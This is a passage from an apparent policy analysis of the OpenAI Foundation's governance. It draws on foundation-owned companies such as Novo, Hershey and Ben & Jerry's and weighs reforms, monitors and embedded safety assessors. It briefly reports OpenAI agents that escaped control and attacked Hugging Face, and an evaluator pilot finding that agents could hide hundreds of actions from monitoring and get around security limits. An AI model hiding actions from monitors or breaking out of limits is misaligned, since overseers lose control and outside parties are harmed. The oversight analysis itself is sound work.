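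The change also brought the two boards closer together. Sørensen planned to chair the company for two or three years and told investors that this was "not at all a procedure and process and governance that we want" for the future, according to BioSpace's *Novo Foundation Replaces Pharma's Board*. Lars Green, another member of the Foundation's board, was to succeed him as chair of Novo Holdings. A temporary overlap to fix a problem seems reasonable if it ends once the problem is fixed.

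### Pennsylvania stops the Hershey sale

A public official, rather than a foundation, exercised control in the Hershey case. The Milton Hershey School Trust supports a school for needy children and controls the chocolate maker Hershey Company. In July 2002 its trustees announced they would sell their controlling stake to diversify the trust's investments. Lincoln Daily News' *Hershey Trust reaches* reports that the chewing gum company Wrigley offered $12.5 billion for Hershey.

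In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, Klick and Sitkoff (2008) used the share price to estimate how the planned sale and its abandonment affected stockholders. The price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the plan. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, objected that a sale would harm the local community and obtained a preliminary injunction. The trustees soon abandoned the sale, and the price fell to $65. Klick and Sitkoff put the loss to all stockholders at roughly $2.7 billion. The trust owned close to a third of the company in 2016. If it owned about as much in 2002, its share of the loss was a little under $900 million, which could have paid for the children's education and care.

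In 2016, Hershey shares still made up more than two-thirds of the trust's holdings, a concentration that Sitkoff, a law professor, called a "needless risk."

Hansmann and Thomsen object that this was one event at one company, and that Hershey's shares did better than the industry and the wider market over the surrounding four years. They are right that the episode does not show that the trust ran Hershey badly, since buyers often pay extra for control of a well-run company. But Hershey's good results do not refute the criticism of the attorney general, because a sale might have given the trust both a higher price and a safer portfolio.

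According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust*, Pennsylvania's attorney general argued that "the public is the ultimate beneficiary of all charitable trusts." On that view, he could protect local jobs even though Milton Hershey had left his money for children. The same argument could apply to OpenAI, which is meant to benefit all of humanity. An attorney general could use it to stop a dangerous decision, or to protect an employer that matters to voters.

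### Why there are few American examples

American tax law distinguishes private foundations, which typically get most of their money from one donor or a small group, from public charities, which have broader support or do certain kinds of work, such as running a hospital. Since 1969, a private foundation and its insiders together generally cannot own more than 20% of a company's voting shares. A foundation that does not sell the excess in time can face a tax of up to 200% of the excess shares' value. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the rule is meant to stop business owners from keeping control of a company by giving it to a foundation.

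The rule nearly forced Newman's Own Foundation to give up the food company that the actor Paul Newman had left it. The foundation had until November 2018 to sell, as Nonprofit Quarterly (2018) reported, but Congress created an exception in February 2018. A private foundation may now own a business if it owns 100% of it, receives all its profits for charity, and lets it operate independently. Adler & Colvin (2018), a law firm, thought that most family foundations would have to change how they were run to qualify. An AI developer with outside investors could not qualify.

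The 5% payout rule is another obstacle. Suppose a private foundation held $100 billion of shares in a company that paid a 1% dividend. It would receive $1 billion and owe $5 billion, so it would have to find another $4 billion, probably by selling shares. Over time, such sales would shrink its stake even if the 20% limit did not apply. Danish foundations have no fixed payout percentage, and their boards can let a company reinvest most of what it earns.

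The OpenAI Foundation avoids both rules because it is a public charity, a classification that depends largely on the sources of a charity's support. Owning a large stake in a company does not by itself make a charity a private foundation. The Hershey trust also avoids the rules, but because the law treats it as a supporting organisation, a charity that exists to support another one.

Congress wrote strict rules for foundations that depend on a wealthy donor, but Eldar and Ørberg point out that other nonprofits can control companies with few safeguards against outside investors, as OpenAI's nonprofit did.

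### What an AI developer can learn

The Danish companies are good evidence that boards without owners do not inevitably become lazy or incompetent. They also suggest that a foundation should have mostly separate directors, with perhaps one or two who know the company from inside. The foundation's directors also have to regard overseeing the company as their job. A proposed European model law, described by Philea (2026), an association of foundations, would require a foundation's board to oversee its subsidiaries as well as the foundation itself. OpenAI's chair, by contrast, has described the Foundation mainly as a grantmaker.

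AI developers would find the Danish approach to finance harder to copy. Foundation-owned companies tend to borrow little, and a foundation that wants to keep control has limited room to sell new shares. A brewery can grow at the pace its profits allow, but an AI developer that did the same would probably fall behind within a year or two, so it has to keep raising money from investors.

The directors' motives may not suit an AI developer either. Hansmann and Thomsen suspect that Danish foundations work well partly because their directors see themselves as the founder's heirs and want the company he built to prosper. Carlsberg's directors can act on that loyalty without much conflict. At an AI developer, it could make directors reluctant to stop a release that the company badly wanted.

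## Should a board with a public mission answer to anyone outside it?

Unlike Carlsberg's directors, those of an AI developer may have to choose between profit and the mission. If they hold back a profitable model because it might be dangerous, somebody loses money, and it matters a great deal whether that person can remove them. Insulating directors from removal and outside pressure makes it easier for them to be cautious, but it also protects them when they are mistaken or have stopped caring about the mission.

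### The case for insulation

The drawbacks of caution are usually easier to see than its benefits. If OpenAI delays a model by two months, its investors can count the lost sales. If the delay prevents a disaster, nobody can be sure it did, because the disaster never happens. Investors who judge a board by what they can see will therefore tend to push it towards too little caution, even if none of them wants an accident.

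Even investors who care about safety may act against it. The economists Oliver Hart (who later signed the open letter against OpenAI's first restructuring plan) and Luigi Zingales explained why in a 2017 paper. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) starts from their argument. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and a bidder offers $110 because he plans to scrap an expensive safety programme. A stockholder with ten shares may want the programme to continue. But her shares will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so refusing costs her $100 and probably wouldn't save the programme. If most stockholders reason this way, the bid will succeed.

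Directors can foresee this, so they may scrap the programme themselves to keep the share price up and deter bidders. Hart and Zingales also thought many directors believe they have a legal duty to maximise stockholders' returns, and would cut the programme even without a bidder. They called the result "amoral drift." Their possible remedies included writing the mission into the company's charter, giving some shares extra votes, and entrenching a board like that of a charitable foundation. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried all of these.

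Other outsiders have their own weaknesses. An elected official may think mostly about the next election, and Pennsylvania's attorney general was running for governor when he opposed the Hershey sale. A government agency that buys a developer's models may want them sooner, and a regulator may grow too close to the industry it supervises. So someone can favour insulating directors from outsiders without thinking the directors are especially wise, if they think any replacements would do worse.

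### When nobody can correct the directors

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, gave the most direct argument against insulation. They called directors like OpenAI's "agents without principals" because the people they serve cannot replace them. Most critics expect such directors to give in to commercial pressure and do too little for the mission. Fried and Reiter thought they might also do too much, hurting both investors and the mission.

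The main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to a separate board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission," while Unilever kept control of operations and finances. The two sides settled their disagreements in private for about twenty years. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the board announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel.

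Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold their Unilever securities. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and the company lost more in market value than Ben & Jerry's was worth, though Unilever had other problems in those years, so the dispute may not explain the whole loss. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. Ben & Jerry's directors had said such sales were inconsistent with the social mission, but they could not stop them.

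Fried and Reiter saw the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, when the board's attempt to remove Altman endangered the investors' money and safety-minded researchers later left to start possible competitors. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they wrote that the 2025 restructuring did little to reduce the risk. They thought Anthropic was safer for investors because, under the arrangements they examined before its listing, a supermajority of stockholders could get rid of the trust. But they recognised that this power also made the trust less able to protect the public.

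Two cases are not many, and Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses. In both cases, the insulated directors could make a decision but could not carry it through, because Unilever still controlled Ben & Jerry's operations, and OpenAI's staff and Microsoft controlled much of what OpenAI needed to continue. The two failures may therefore have come as much from giving the boards too little practical power as from giving them too much freedom. Fried and Reiter did not claim to know whether fully insulated directors at OpenAI are good or bad for society.

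The breadth of the mission makes mistakes harder to identify. Gadinis (2026), in slides for a course on corporate AI law, observed that these legal structures give people committed to the mission more freedom to choose but "no direction." At OpenAI, Toner could argue in 2023 that destroying the company might be consistent with benefiting humanity, and Altman could argue in 2025 that benefiting humanity might require trillions of dollars. Neither argument is obviously outside the mission. A director accused of betraying a mission this broad will nearly always have a defence, and outsiders will have trouble disproving it.

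### Directors who answer to every stakeholder

Stakeholder governance asks directors to serve employees, customers and others whom a company affects, as well as its stockholders. A common objection is that this makes directors less accountable, because almost any decision helps some group and directors can cite that group to justify whatever they want to do. *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2021) supports this kind of objection with an analysis of directors' incentives.

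Stakeholder governance relies on corporate leaders choosing to protect people who usually cannot vote them out or sue them. Bebchuk and Tallarita questioned why leaders would do this. Investors appoint the directors of an ordinary company, and leaders' pay often depends on the share price. In Fried and Reiter's summary of the argument, this gives directors reason to favour stockholders whenever stockholders' interests conflict with other people's. The promise to stakeholders therefore has little effect when keeping it would be expensive.

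In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Bebchuk and Tallarita conclude that a promise to serve stakeholders raises false hopes that corporate leaders will protect the public voluntarily, which can delay laws that would do so more reliably. They also warn that it can serve a "managerialist agenda." For instance, a chief executive whose stockholders complain about poor results can tell them he was looking after the employees, and tell the employees he has to think of the stockholders.

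The argument about incentives applies only partly to OpenAI. Investors do not appoint the OpenAI Foundation's directors, so the directors have less reason to favour them. But this also means that investors do not discipline the directors, so the worry about unaccountable leaders is more serious at OpenAI than at an ordinary company.

There are two good replies. First, OpenAI Group's directors are not allowed to balance safety against stockholders' interests, because the restructuring agreements require them to consider the mission alone. This gives them less room to play one group off against another, though they still have to decide what the mission requires. Second, a board can be useful before better laws exist. Fried and Reiter see some value in guardians inside the company because they accept that governments have limited ability to regulate such a quickly changing technology.

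It still seems right to judge such boards by Bebchuk and Tallarita's warning about false hopes. A lawmaker who puts off regulation because OpenAI has a safety committee is relying on directors whom the lawmaker cannot replace.

### How staff and suppliers pull a protected board towards profit

Others with money at stake can still pressure a board that is protected from stockholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people. Startups rarely have enough cash to pay for scarce researchers and computing power, so they pay partly in equity. The researchers and suppliers, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders," then want higher profits, as investors do, but they can also withhold labor or computing power the company can't do without.

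Employees of an ordinary company have some reason to dislike risk, because they may lose their jobs if a risky strategy fails. Sought-after AI researchers can easily find other work, so they have less to lose and may gain a fortune if the company succeeds. In February 2024, OpenAI's employees could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Suppliers also had leverage. Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would effectively be paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

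Tallarita reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI in a December 2023 article, which the legal scholar Matteo Gatti reviewed for Jotwell. Tallarita argued that a company can forbid itself to pursue profit, but its researchers can take their knowledge to a competitor that has no such rule. He added that stricter rules make it harder to raise money, because investors would rather fund a company with ambiguous rules than one that had completely ruled out putting profit first. He also doubted that control over a company's assets would help much if an AI system became uncontrollable, because the company might be unable to turn it off. He therefore wanted governments to adopt controls like those for nuclear weapons, with corporate governance helping in the meantime.

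This theory explains the events of November 2023 well, and the removal of the profit caps two years later. It explains less well how the attorneys general got OpenAI to abandon its plan to end the nonprofit's control, or why the Safety and Security Committee has delayed models. Staff do not always favour profit, either. A group of OpenAI employees left over safety and founded Anthropic, and ten former employees signed the letter opposing OpenAI's first restructuring plan.

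Both companies have also raised enormous sums without giving investors control of the board. This is compatible with Tallarita's claim about capital, because the companies told investors that they might forgo profit but didn't promise to, and he expected investors to accept that sort of ambiguity. A better test of his claim will come if one of them repeatedly gives up revenue and then needs more money.

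Fried and Reiter also argue that if one or two developers are cautious, the others will take the opportunities they leave. This is a serious objection to delaying a model when a competitor will release something equally dangerous a few weeks later. It is weaker when the danger comes from the developer running its own model, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because a competitor's launch would not have made those agents any safer.

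### What a delayed release would cost the Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has its own financial reason to hesitate over a delay, because nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI. In November 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, excluding the new money they were putting in. Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars pour une valorisation de 1 250 milliards* (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, confirmed the figure. The Foundation probably owns between 22.3% and 26% of the company, depending on how much the March round diluted its share.

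Suppose the Safety and Security Committee delays a model and the company's value falls by 2%, or $25 billion.

| Foundation's stake before the November round | Value of its shares | Loss from the delay | Loss if it had already sold half its shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | $325 billion | $6.5 billion | $3.25 billion |
| 22.3% | $279 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.8 billion |

These figures leave out the Foundation's warrant for more OpenAI shares, which would probably lose a larger percentage of its value.

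The delay would cost the Foundation roughly six times the $1 billion of grants it pledged in March for the following year.

The 2% is only an assumption, and the loss might not last. If the model went on sale two months later and OpenAI's value recovered, the Foundation would lose very little unless it had sold shares in the meantime. Investors' moods can also affect the valuation much more than one release does. OpenAI had hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, or $1.5 trillion according to investors quoted in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026), so it ended up at least 10% short.

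Even a director who owns no OpenAI shares and cares only about the mission could face a conflict. The $6 billion that the delay would cost the Foundation could pay for a great deal of medical research, while the delay may only slightly reduce the chance of an accident. It is unclear whether the safety rule lets her consider that loss, because the Foundation is a stockholder but holds its money for the mission. Recusal does not help, because every Foundation director has a duty to the same endowment. That includes Kolter and Christiano, who do not sit on the company's board.

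The money is also easier to measure than the safety benefit, because a board can report how many grants it made but not how many accidents it prevented. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, argued in WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) that people tend to focus on whether OpenAI's wealth serves a charitable purpose, but that it is equally important whether the product itself serves humanity.

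Owning shares also gives the Foundation a financial reason to prevent accidents. Suppose an accident would halve OpenAI's value. A delay that costs 2% of that value would pay for itself only if it made the accident at least four percentage points less likely. If it made the accident only one point less likely, the company would lose 2% of its value to save an expected 0.5%. The delay might still be right for the mission, since an accident that bad would probably hurt many people who own no shares in OpenAI.

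### What selling shares would change

A delay would cost the Foundation less if it sold some of its OpenAI shares and bought other investments. It could sell ordinary shares without losing its power to appoint directors, which comes from its Class N stock. But it would lose some protection against other stockholders, who can remove a director with a two-thirds vote. If it sold half its 22.3% stake, they would need the votes of about 75% of their shares to remove a director, down from 86%.

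Selling half its shares would not remove the Foundation's conflict, because the delay would still cost it about three times its planned grants for a year. Selling 90% would reduce the loss to about $600 million. The new investments would need to be fairly unrelated to AI, since shares in companies like Microsoft and Nvidia might also lose value after bad news at OpenAI.

A sale this large would take time. Half the Foundation's shares are worth more than the $122 billion OpenAI raised in its record round in March, and buyers might take a quick sale as a sign that the Foundation had lost confidence. Selling would be easier after OpenAI lists its shares.

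Diversifying also means giving up possible gains. If the Foundation had sold half its shares at the restructuring, it would have received about $65 billion for shares now worth roughly $140 billion to $160 billion. Its directors would have had trouble defending that to anyone who saw the Foundation mainly as a grantmaker. If its main job is to oversee the company, the loss might have been acceptable, because directors could then have delayed a release without worrying about the endowment.

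### Which tradeoffs better design could ease

A developer that has lost control of a system may have only hours to act, which is too little time for its board to consult the public first. The board can stop the system immediately and consult people before restarting it, so a sensible rule would require less consultation for a pause than for a decision that is hard to reverse. But no rule can prevent a competitor from getting ahead during the pause.

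Expertise and representativeness also conflict. Few people can judge whether a test of a model's hacking ability was any good, and many of them have worked for AI developers or hope to. Directors from outside the industry would have fewer such ties but would understand less of what the company told them. Tallarita recommended directors with varied viewpoints and more mental distance from the business. Having their own technical staff could help such directors, but they would still need to know when to distrust that staff.

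Raising capital limits a board's control even when investors have no votes. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. At that rate, the $15 billion it raised in November would cover roughly four months of losses. Investors can decline to fund the next round, and better voting rules would not replace their money.

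*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers two kinds of debt that might reduce this pressure. A company would not have to repay the first kind if it met its social goals. The second would turn into shares if the company abandoned its mission, reducing existing stockholders' percentage. Either could raise cash to pay staff and suppliers, so that fewer of them held equity. But the lenders would have to accept low returns for the sake of the mission, and probably far too few would do so to fund a frontier developer.

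Changing how staff are paid looks more practical. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests giving employees more shares after about three years if the company meets its safety goals, and fewer if it does not. Whoever measured safety would have great influence over everyone's pay, and some dangers might appear only after employees had received their shares. The chapter cites research showing that companies set similar social and environmental targets so low that executives nearly always meet them. An independent body could set harder targets, but it would need access to the company's test results.

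The vagueness of the mission is easier to reduce, though nobody can define "all of humanity" precisely enough to settle every dispute. Directors can say in advance which tests a model must pass and record their reasons for any exception. An outsider could then check whether they had kept their word without having to decide what benefits humanity.

An outsider could have the right to see the evidence and to act if directors enriched themselves, ignored their own rules or abandoned the mission, without needing the power to dismiss them whenever caution proved expensive. This would preserve most of the protection that cautious directors need, but it would not stop a board that followed every procedure and still made a terrible decision. Anyone who could overturn that decision could also overturn a wise one because it cost too much.

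## What would make the board more independent and easier to check?

Some reforms could make the OpenAI Foundation's directors harder for management to steer, even if the directors kept choosing their own successors. These reforms would change who may sit on the board, what the directors know, or who checks their work. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter has since testified that his committee formally delayed two models, which is some evidence of control, but the public learned of it only because Musk sued. Better rules would make such evidence routinely available to the public.

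### Changing who sits on the board

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also serve on the company's board. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked for a second director who served only the nonprofit, and OpenAI appointed Christiano that month. A majority of nonprofit-only directors would make the board much more independent. If four of the dual directors left OpenAI Group's board, the Foundation would have six directors with no duty to the company, enough to replace the company's board without the vote of anyone on it. Reaching a majority only by adding directors would take eight new ones and expand the Foundation's board to 19.

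OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance, and directors who never attended the company's meetings would know less about it. But Kolter and Christiano already attend as observers, and others could do the same. The Danish evidence also suggests keeping one or two shared directors rather than none. A bigger obstacle is that the dual directors would have to vote to give up their own majority, and the attorneys general had to require even the second nonprofit-only seat. It might be easier to start with the Safety and Security Committee, where the dual directors probably outnumber the others by only three to two. Replacing one of them with a new nonprofit-only director would reverse that ratio.

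A stricter test of independence would change the company's board too. That board now decides for itself which business ties matter. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to disclose the standard it uses and which directors meet it. OpenAI could also fix the standard in advance and count ties to customers and suppliers. Nasdaq's ordinary test would not help much, because it generally counts payments between two companies only if they exceed 5% of the recipient's revenue. Sierra's payments to OpenAI could be vital to Sierra and still be far below 5% of OpenAI's revenue.

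It would make more sense to ask how much a director's own business depends on OpenAI than to exclude every customer. Taylor, who runs Sierra, would probably fail such a test, and Vince, who runs a very large bank, would probably pass. The main objection to excluding every customer is that nearly every big company may soon buy something from OpenAI, so the rule would rule out most experienced executives. A test of dependence would avoid that problem. If all six commercial ties that Not For Private Gain listed were disqualifying, OpenAI Group would have to replace at least two directors to have an independent majority.

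Directors' investments are a separate problem. *OpenAI Report Card* points out that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo hold personal stakes in Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring agreements. Altman's stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion, including about $1.7 billion in Helion. These facts alone don't establish what the website calls "a pattern of self-dealing," since a director's stake in a supplier does not prove that OpenAI overpaid it.

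The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI lists its shares. A simple limit on directors' investments would go further than this scrutiny. A director with more than a certain amount invested in OpenAI's suppliers would have to sell the excess or leave the board. Shares in private companies are hard to sell quickly, so OpenAI might have to give directors a few years to sell. Recusal is less drastic, but it would help little when the board decides how much computing power OpenAI needs, because that decision affects the value of every chip supplier.

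### Giving the nonprofit its own people

The obvious remedy for Not For Private Gain's complaint about staffing is for the Foundation to employ researchers who work only for the Safety and Security Committee and check the company's tests. The Foundation should be able to afford them, since twenty researchers at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, or 2% of the grants it pledged in March.

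Hiring the researchers may be harder, since AI companies compete for the same people. Everyone with access to an unreleased model is also a security risk, and OpenAI could object on those grounds. But OpenAI now gives access to people from four outside organisations, and a small Foundation team would add little to the risk.

Not For Private Gain also asks whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers. This would matter most when the company wants something from the Foundation, such as approval for a new class of voting stock before going public. Shared lawyers would then be advising both sides of the negotiation. Separate lawyers might make it slower and less friendly, but some friction is useful because the Foundation is supposed to supervise the company.

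The campaigners also want the Foundation to have an independent chief executive with experience in both overseeing a company and giving money away. She would work full-time and could notice, for instance, if nobody had told the committee about an escaped agent. But the board could dismiss her, and most of its members also serve the company. Requiring the board to notify the attorneys general before dismissing her would give her some protection.

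### What OpenAI could publish

OpenAI Group can largely decide for itself what goes into its annual report on the mission. Not For Private Gain asked for eight things:

- what counts as a safety and security decision, including the wording of the contract that gives the committee its approval right;
- when and how the committee has used its authority, including any part it played before the Hugging Face attack or in the Pentagon contract;
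- how much money, staff and access to OpenAI's technology the committee receives, in figures that readers can compare from year to year;
- how the company told the committee about safety incidents, and what the committee did in response;
- how dual directors manage their two sets of duties, with examples of actual conflicts;
- whether OpenAI still stands by its charter's promise to help a careful project that gets close to AGI first, and how it has prepared to do so;
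- whether the Foundation's powers and the committee's contractual rights would survive a stock-market listing;
- which of the company's directors count as independent, by what standard, and who sits on the committees reserved for them.

The contract would probably be the most useful of these, because it should specify what the committee can block. OpenAI could publish the relevant clauses without revealing anything about its models. Publishing the record of interventions would be riskier. A detailed account of why the committee delayed a model might help someone attack the model, and executives might press the committee to make its requests informally to keep them out of the report. OpenAI could avoid most of the security problem by waiting until after the release and then giving the number, length and general cause of the delays.

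The company would also write this report, so it would be describing the work of the committee that supervises it. The committee could write that part itself. Not For Private Gain suggests that, for a stock listing, the Foundation publish any written approvals it gives, which would let outsiders see which protections it had agreed to change.

Dorff and Whitmer (2025) proposed in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* that the company's charter explain what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone. The charter is public and harder to change than a policy. But a definition precise enough to enforce could soon be out of date, so it may be better to put the general commitments in the charter and the tests for meeting them in a document that OpenAI must update.

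### Experts, monitors and private lawsuits

Dorff and Whitmer also thought the mission needed a truly independent enforcer with the resources and incentives to protect the public. They suggested the attorneys general or a commission of AI experts for this role. Attorneys general already have considerable power, but they may struggle to get information.

On November 16, 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, and its complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas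 with "just a smattering of publicly available information," blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had engaged constructively with the state and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). California's allegations were untested when it filed the suit. If the allegation about subpoenas is right, regular meetings with OpenAI's executives have not given the state the information it needs.

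Technical experts could help the state ask better questions. California's agreement with OpenAI already lets the attorney general hire them at the nonprofit's expense, at least to review proposed changes to the structure. The same arrangement could cover routine supervision. Because the attorney general would choose the experts, they would not depend on OpenAI for their next contract. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of critics, asked the attorney general for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether its governance guards against conflicts of interest, according to the Economic Security Project. The experts could do both. The nonprofit would pay them out of charitable funds, but the cost would be tiny beside its stake in the company, which is worth around $200 billion. The experts still could not analyse documents that the company withholds.

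A court-appointed monitor would have better access, because monitors read a company's internal records, interview its staff and report to the judge on whether it is obeying the court's orders. IBTimes UK reports that California seeks injunctions, the return of money, the surrender of profits and civil penalties, but it does not list a monitor among these remedies. Still, Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, and a judge who agreed would need some way of knowing whether it had. If the monitor reported that OpenAI had disobeyed, the judge could punish the company for contempt.

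That would probably influence OpenAI more than the penalties, which are $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, though the court might find many more violations. Any penalty the Foundation paid would also come from charitable money.

California has to win or settle its case before it can get a monitor, and a trial could take years. A settlement might be quicker, and the state has some leverage. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* explains that the attorneys general decided not to object to the restructuring as long as OpenAI meets the conditions, and reserved the right to go to court. The monitor would also need people who understand the technology, because otherwise OpenAI's staff could satisfy them with tests that prove very little.

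Letting more private parties sue, which Dorff and Whitmer did not propose, would help when an attorney general declines to act. California could let established charities with relevant expertise enforce an AI nonprofit's purpose. The danger is that competitors would use such lawsuits to slow each other down, as OpenAI accused Musk of doing. To limit this, the law could exclude competitors and the groups they fund, require notice to the attorney general, and let courts order compliance but not award damages. A charity would still need evidence of a breach before it could sue, so this change would work much better alongside the disclosures that Not For Private Gain calls for.

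### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI. On November 16, the day California sued, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length. (thezvi is Mowshowitz's newsletter.)

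Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

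The public will see some of the results. Apollo plans to publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material but not findings that are merely unfavourable. This is an improvement on July 2025, when OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that it had the final say on what appeared in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. But Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public might therefore hear least about the models that most need watching, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models.

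The terms quoted by thezvi and in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* don't require anyone to send the findings to the Safety and Security Committee or to act on them. An assessor who found a dangerous flaw could tell OpenAI's staff and perhaps eventually the public, but could not delay a release.

An earlier pilot suggests that OpenAI may well act anyway. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security limits. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers had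 not verified this. The public got a summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received.

Critics think the new terms fall well short of Altman's promise. OpenAI can approve the members of some teams and choose which staff they may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read employees' Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. That would discourage most whistleblowers, particularly since OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during outside safety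 work.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for these assessments, that it expects to make them deeper, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This is a fair defence of a pilot, but thezvi notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is what the Foundation's directors most need to know. The Safety and Security Committee could fix much of this by choosing some assessors itself, receiving their reports unredacted and recording how it responded.

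### The White House accord

Under the accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, an independent board committee receives reports from an internal team and an outside auditor. The committee is the last of four layers of protection that Kumari describes in *US AI accord*. In the first three, each company monitors its own models, the internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also covers the audits and the board's oversight of them.

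The committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes what the auditor finds, but the accord is voluntary and adds no legal duty to do so. At OpenAI, the auditor's reports would naturally go to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release and whose members already have legal duties to the mission. If they ignored an auditor's written warning, an attorney general would have much better evidence against them. So the accord could matter more at OpenAI than at a company not controlled by a charity, if the reports go to the nonprofit's committee.

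Much depends on the auditor. The accord sets no common testing method and does not have the government appoint auditors, though the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's review, notes that Trump described the approach as "self-policing." Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warned of a "giant loophole" and asked who audits the auditors. Her company sells AI assurance and might profit from stricter rules, but the question is a good one, because a company that can choose its auditor can choose a less demanding one next year. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that some US legislators want to require independent security audits of the most powerful models. A law could also take the choice of auditor away from the company.

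### Comparing the reforms

The ratings below are rough judgments. "Information" is how much a reform would reveal to people outside management, and "power to sanction" is whether those people could then stop or punish misconduct. "Independence" is how little control management would have over those people.

| Reform | Information | Power to sanction | Independence from management |
|---|---|---|---|
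| Majority of nonprofit-only directors | Medium | High | Medium |
| Stricter test of independence | Low | Low | Medium |
| Limits on directors' outside stakes | Low | Low | Medium |
| Separate lawyers and staff | High | Low | Medium |
| Independent Foundation chief executive | Medium | Low | Medium |
| The eight disclosures | Medium | None | Low |
| Experts working for the attorney general | Medium | Medium | High |
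| Court-appointed monitor | High | High | High |
| Wider standing to sue | Medium | Medium | High |
| Embedded assessors, on the November 2026 terms | Medium | None | Low |
| White House accord's auditor and board committee | Medium | Medium at OpenAI, if reports reach the SSC | Low |

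## Could the public choose or instruct the directors?

In 2016 Sam Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI wanted to let people across much of the world vote for the members of a new governance board. He added that if he were not part of OpenAI, he would want to know why its leaders got to decide what happened to him. Marcus quotes the remark in full in *Sam Altman, then and now*, and *The New Atlantis* also reports it.

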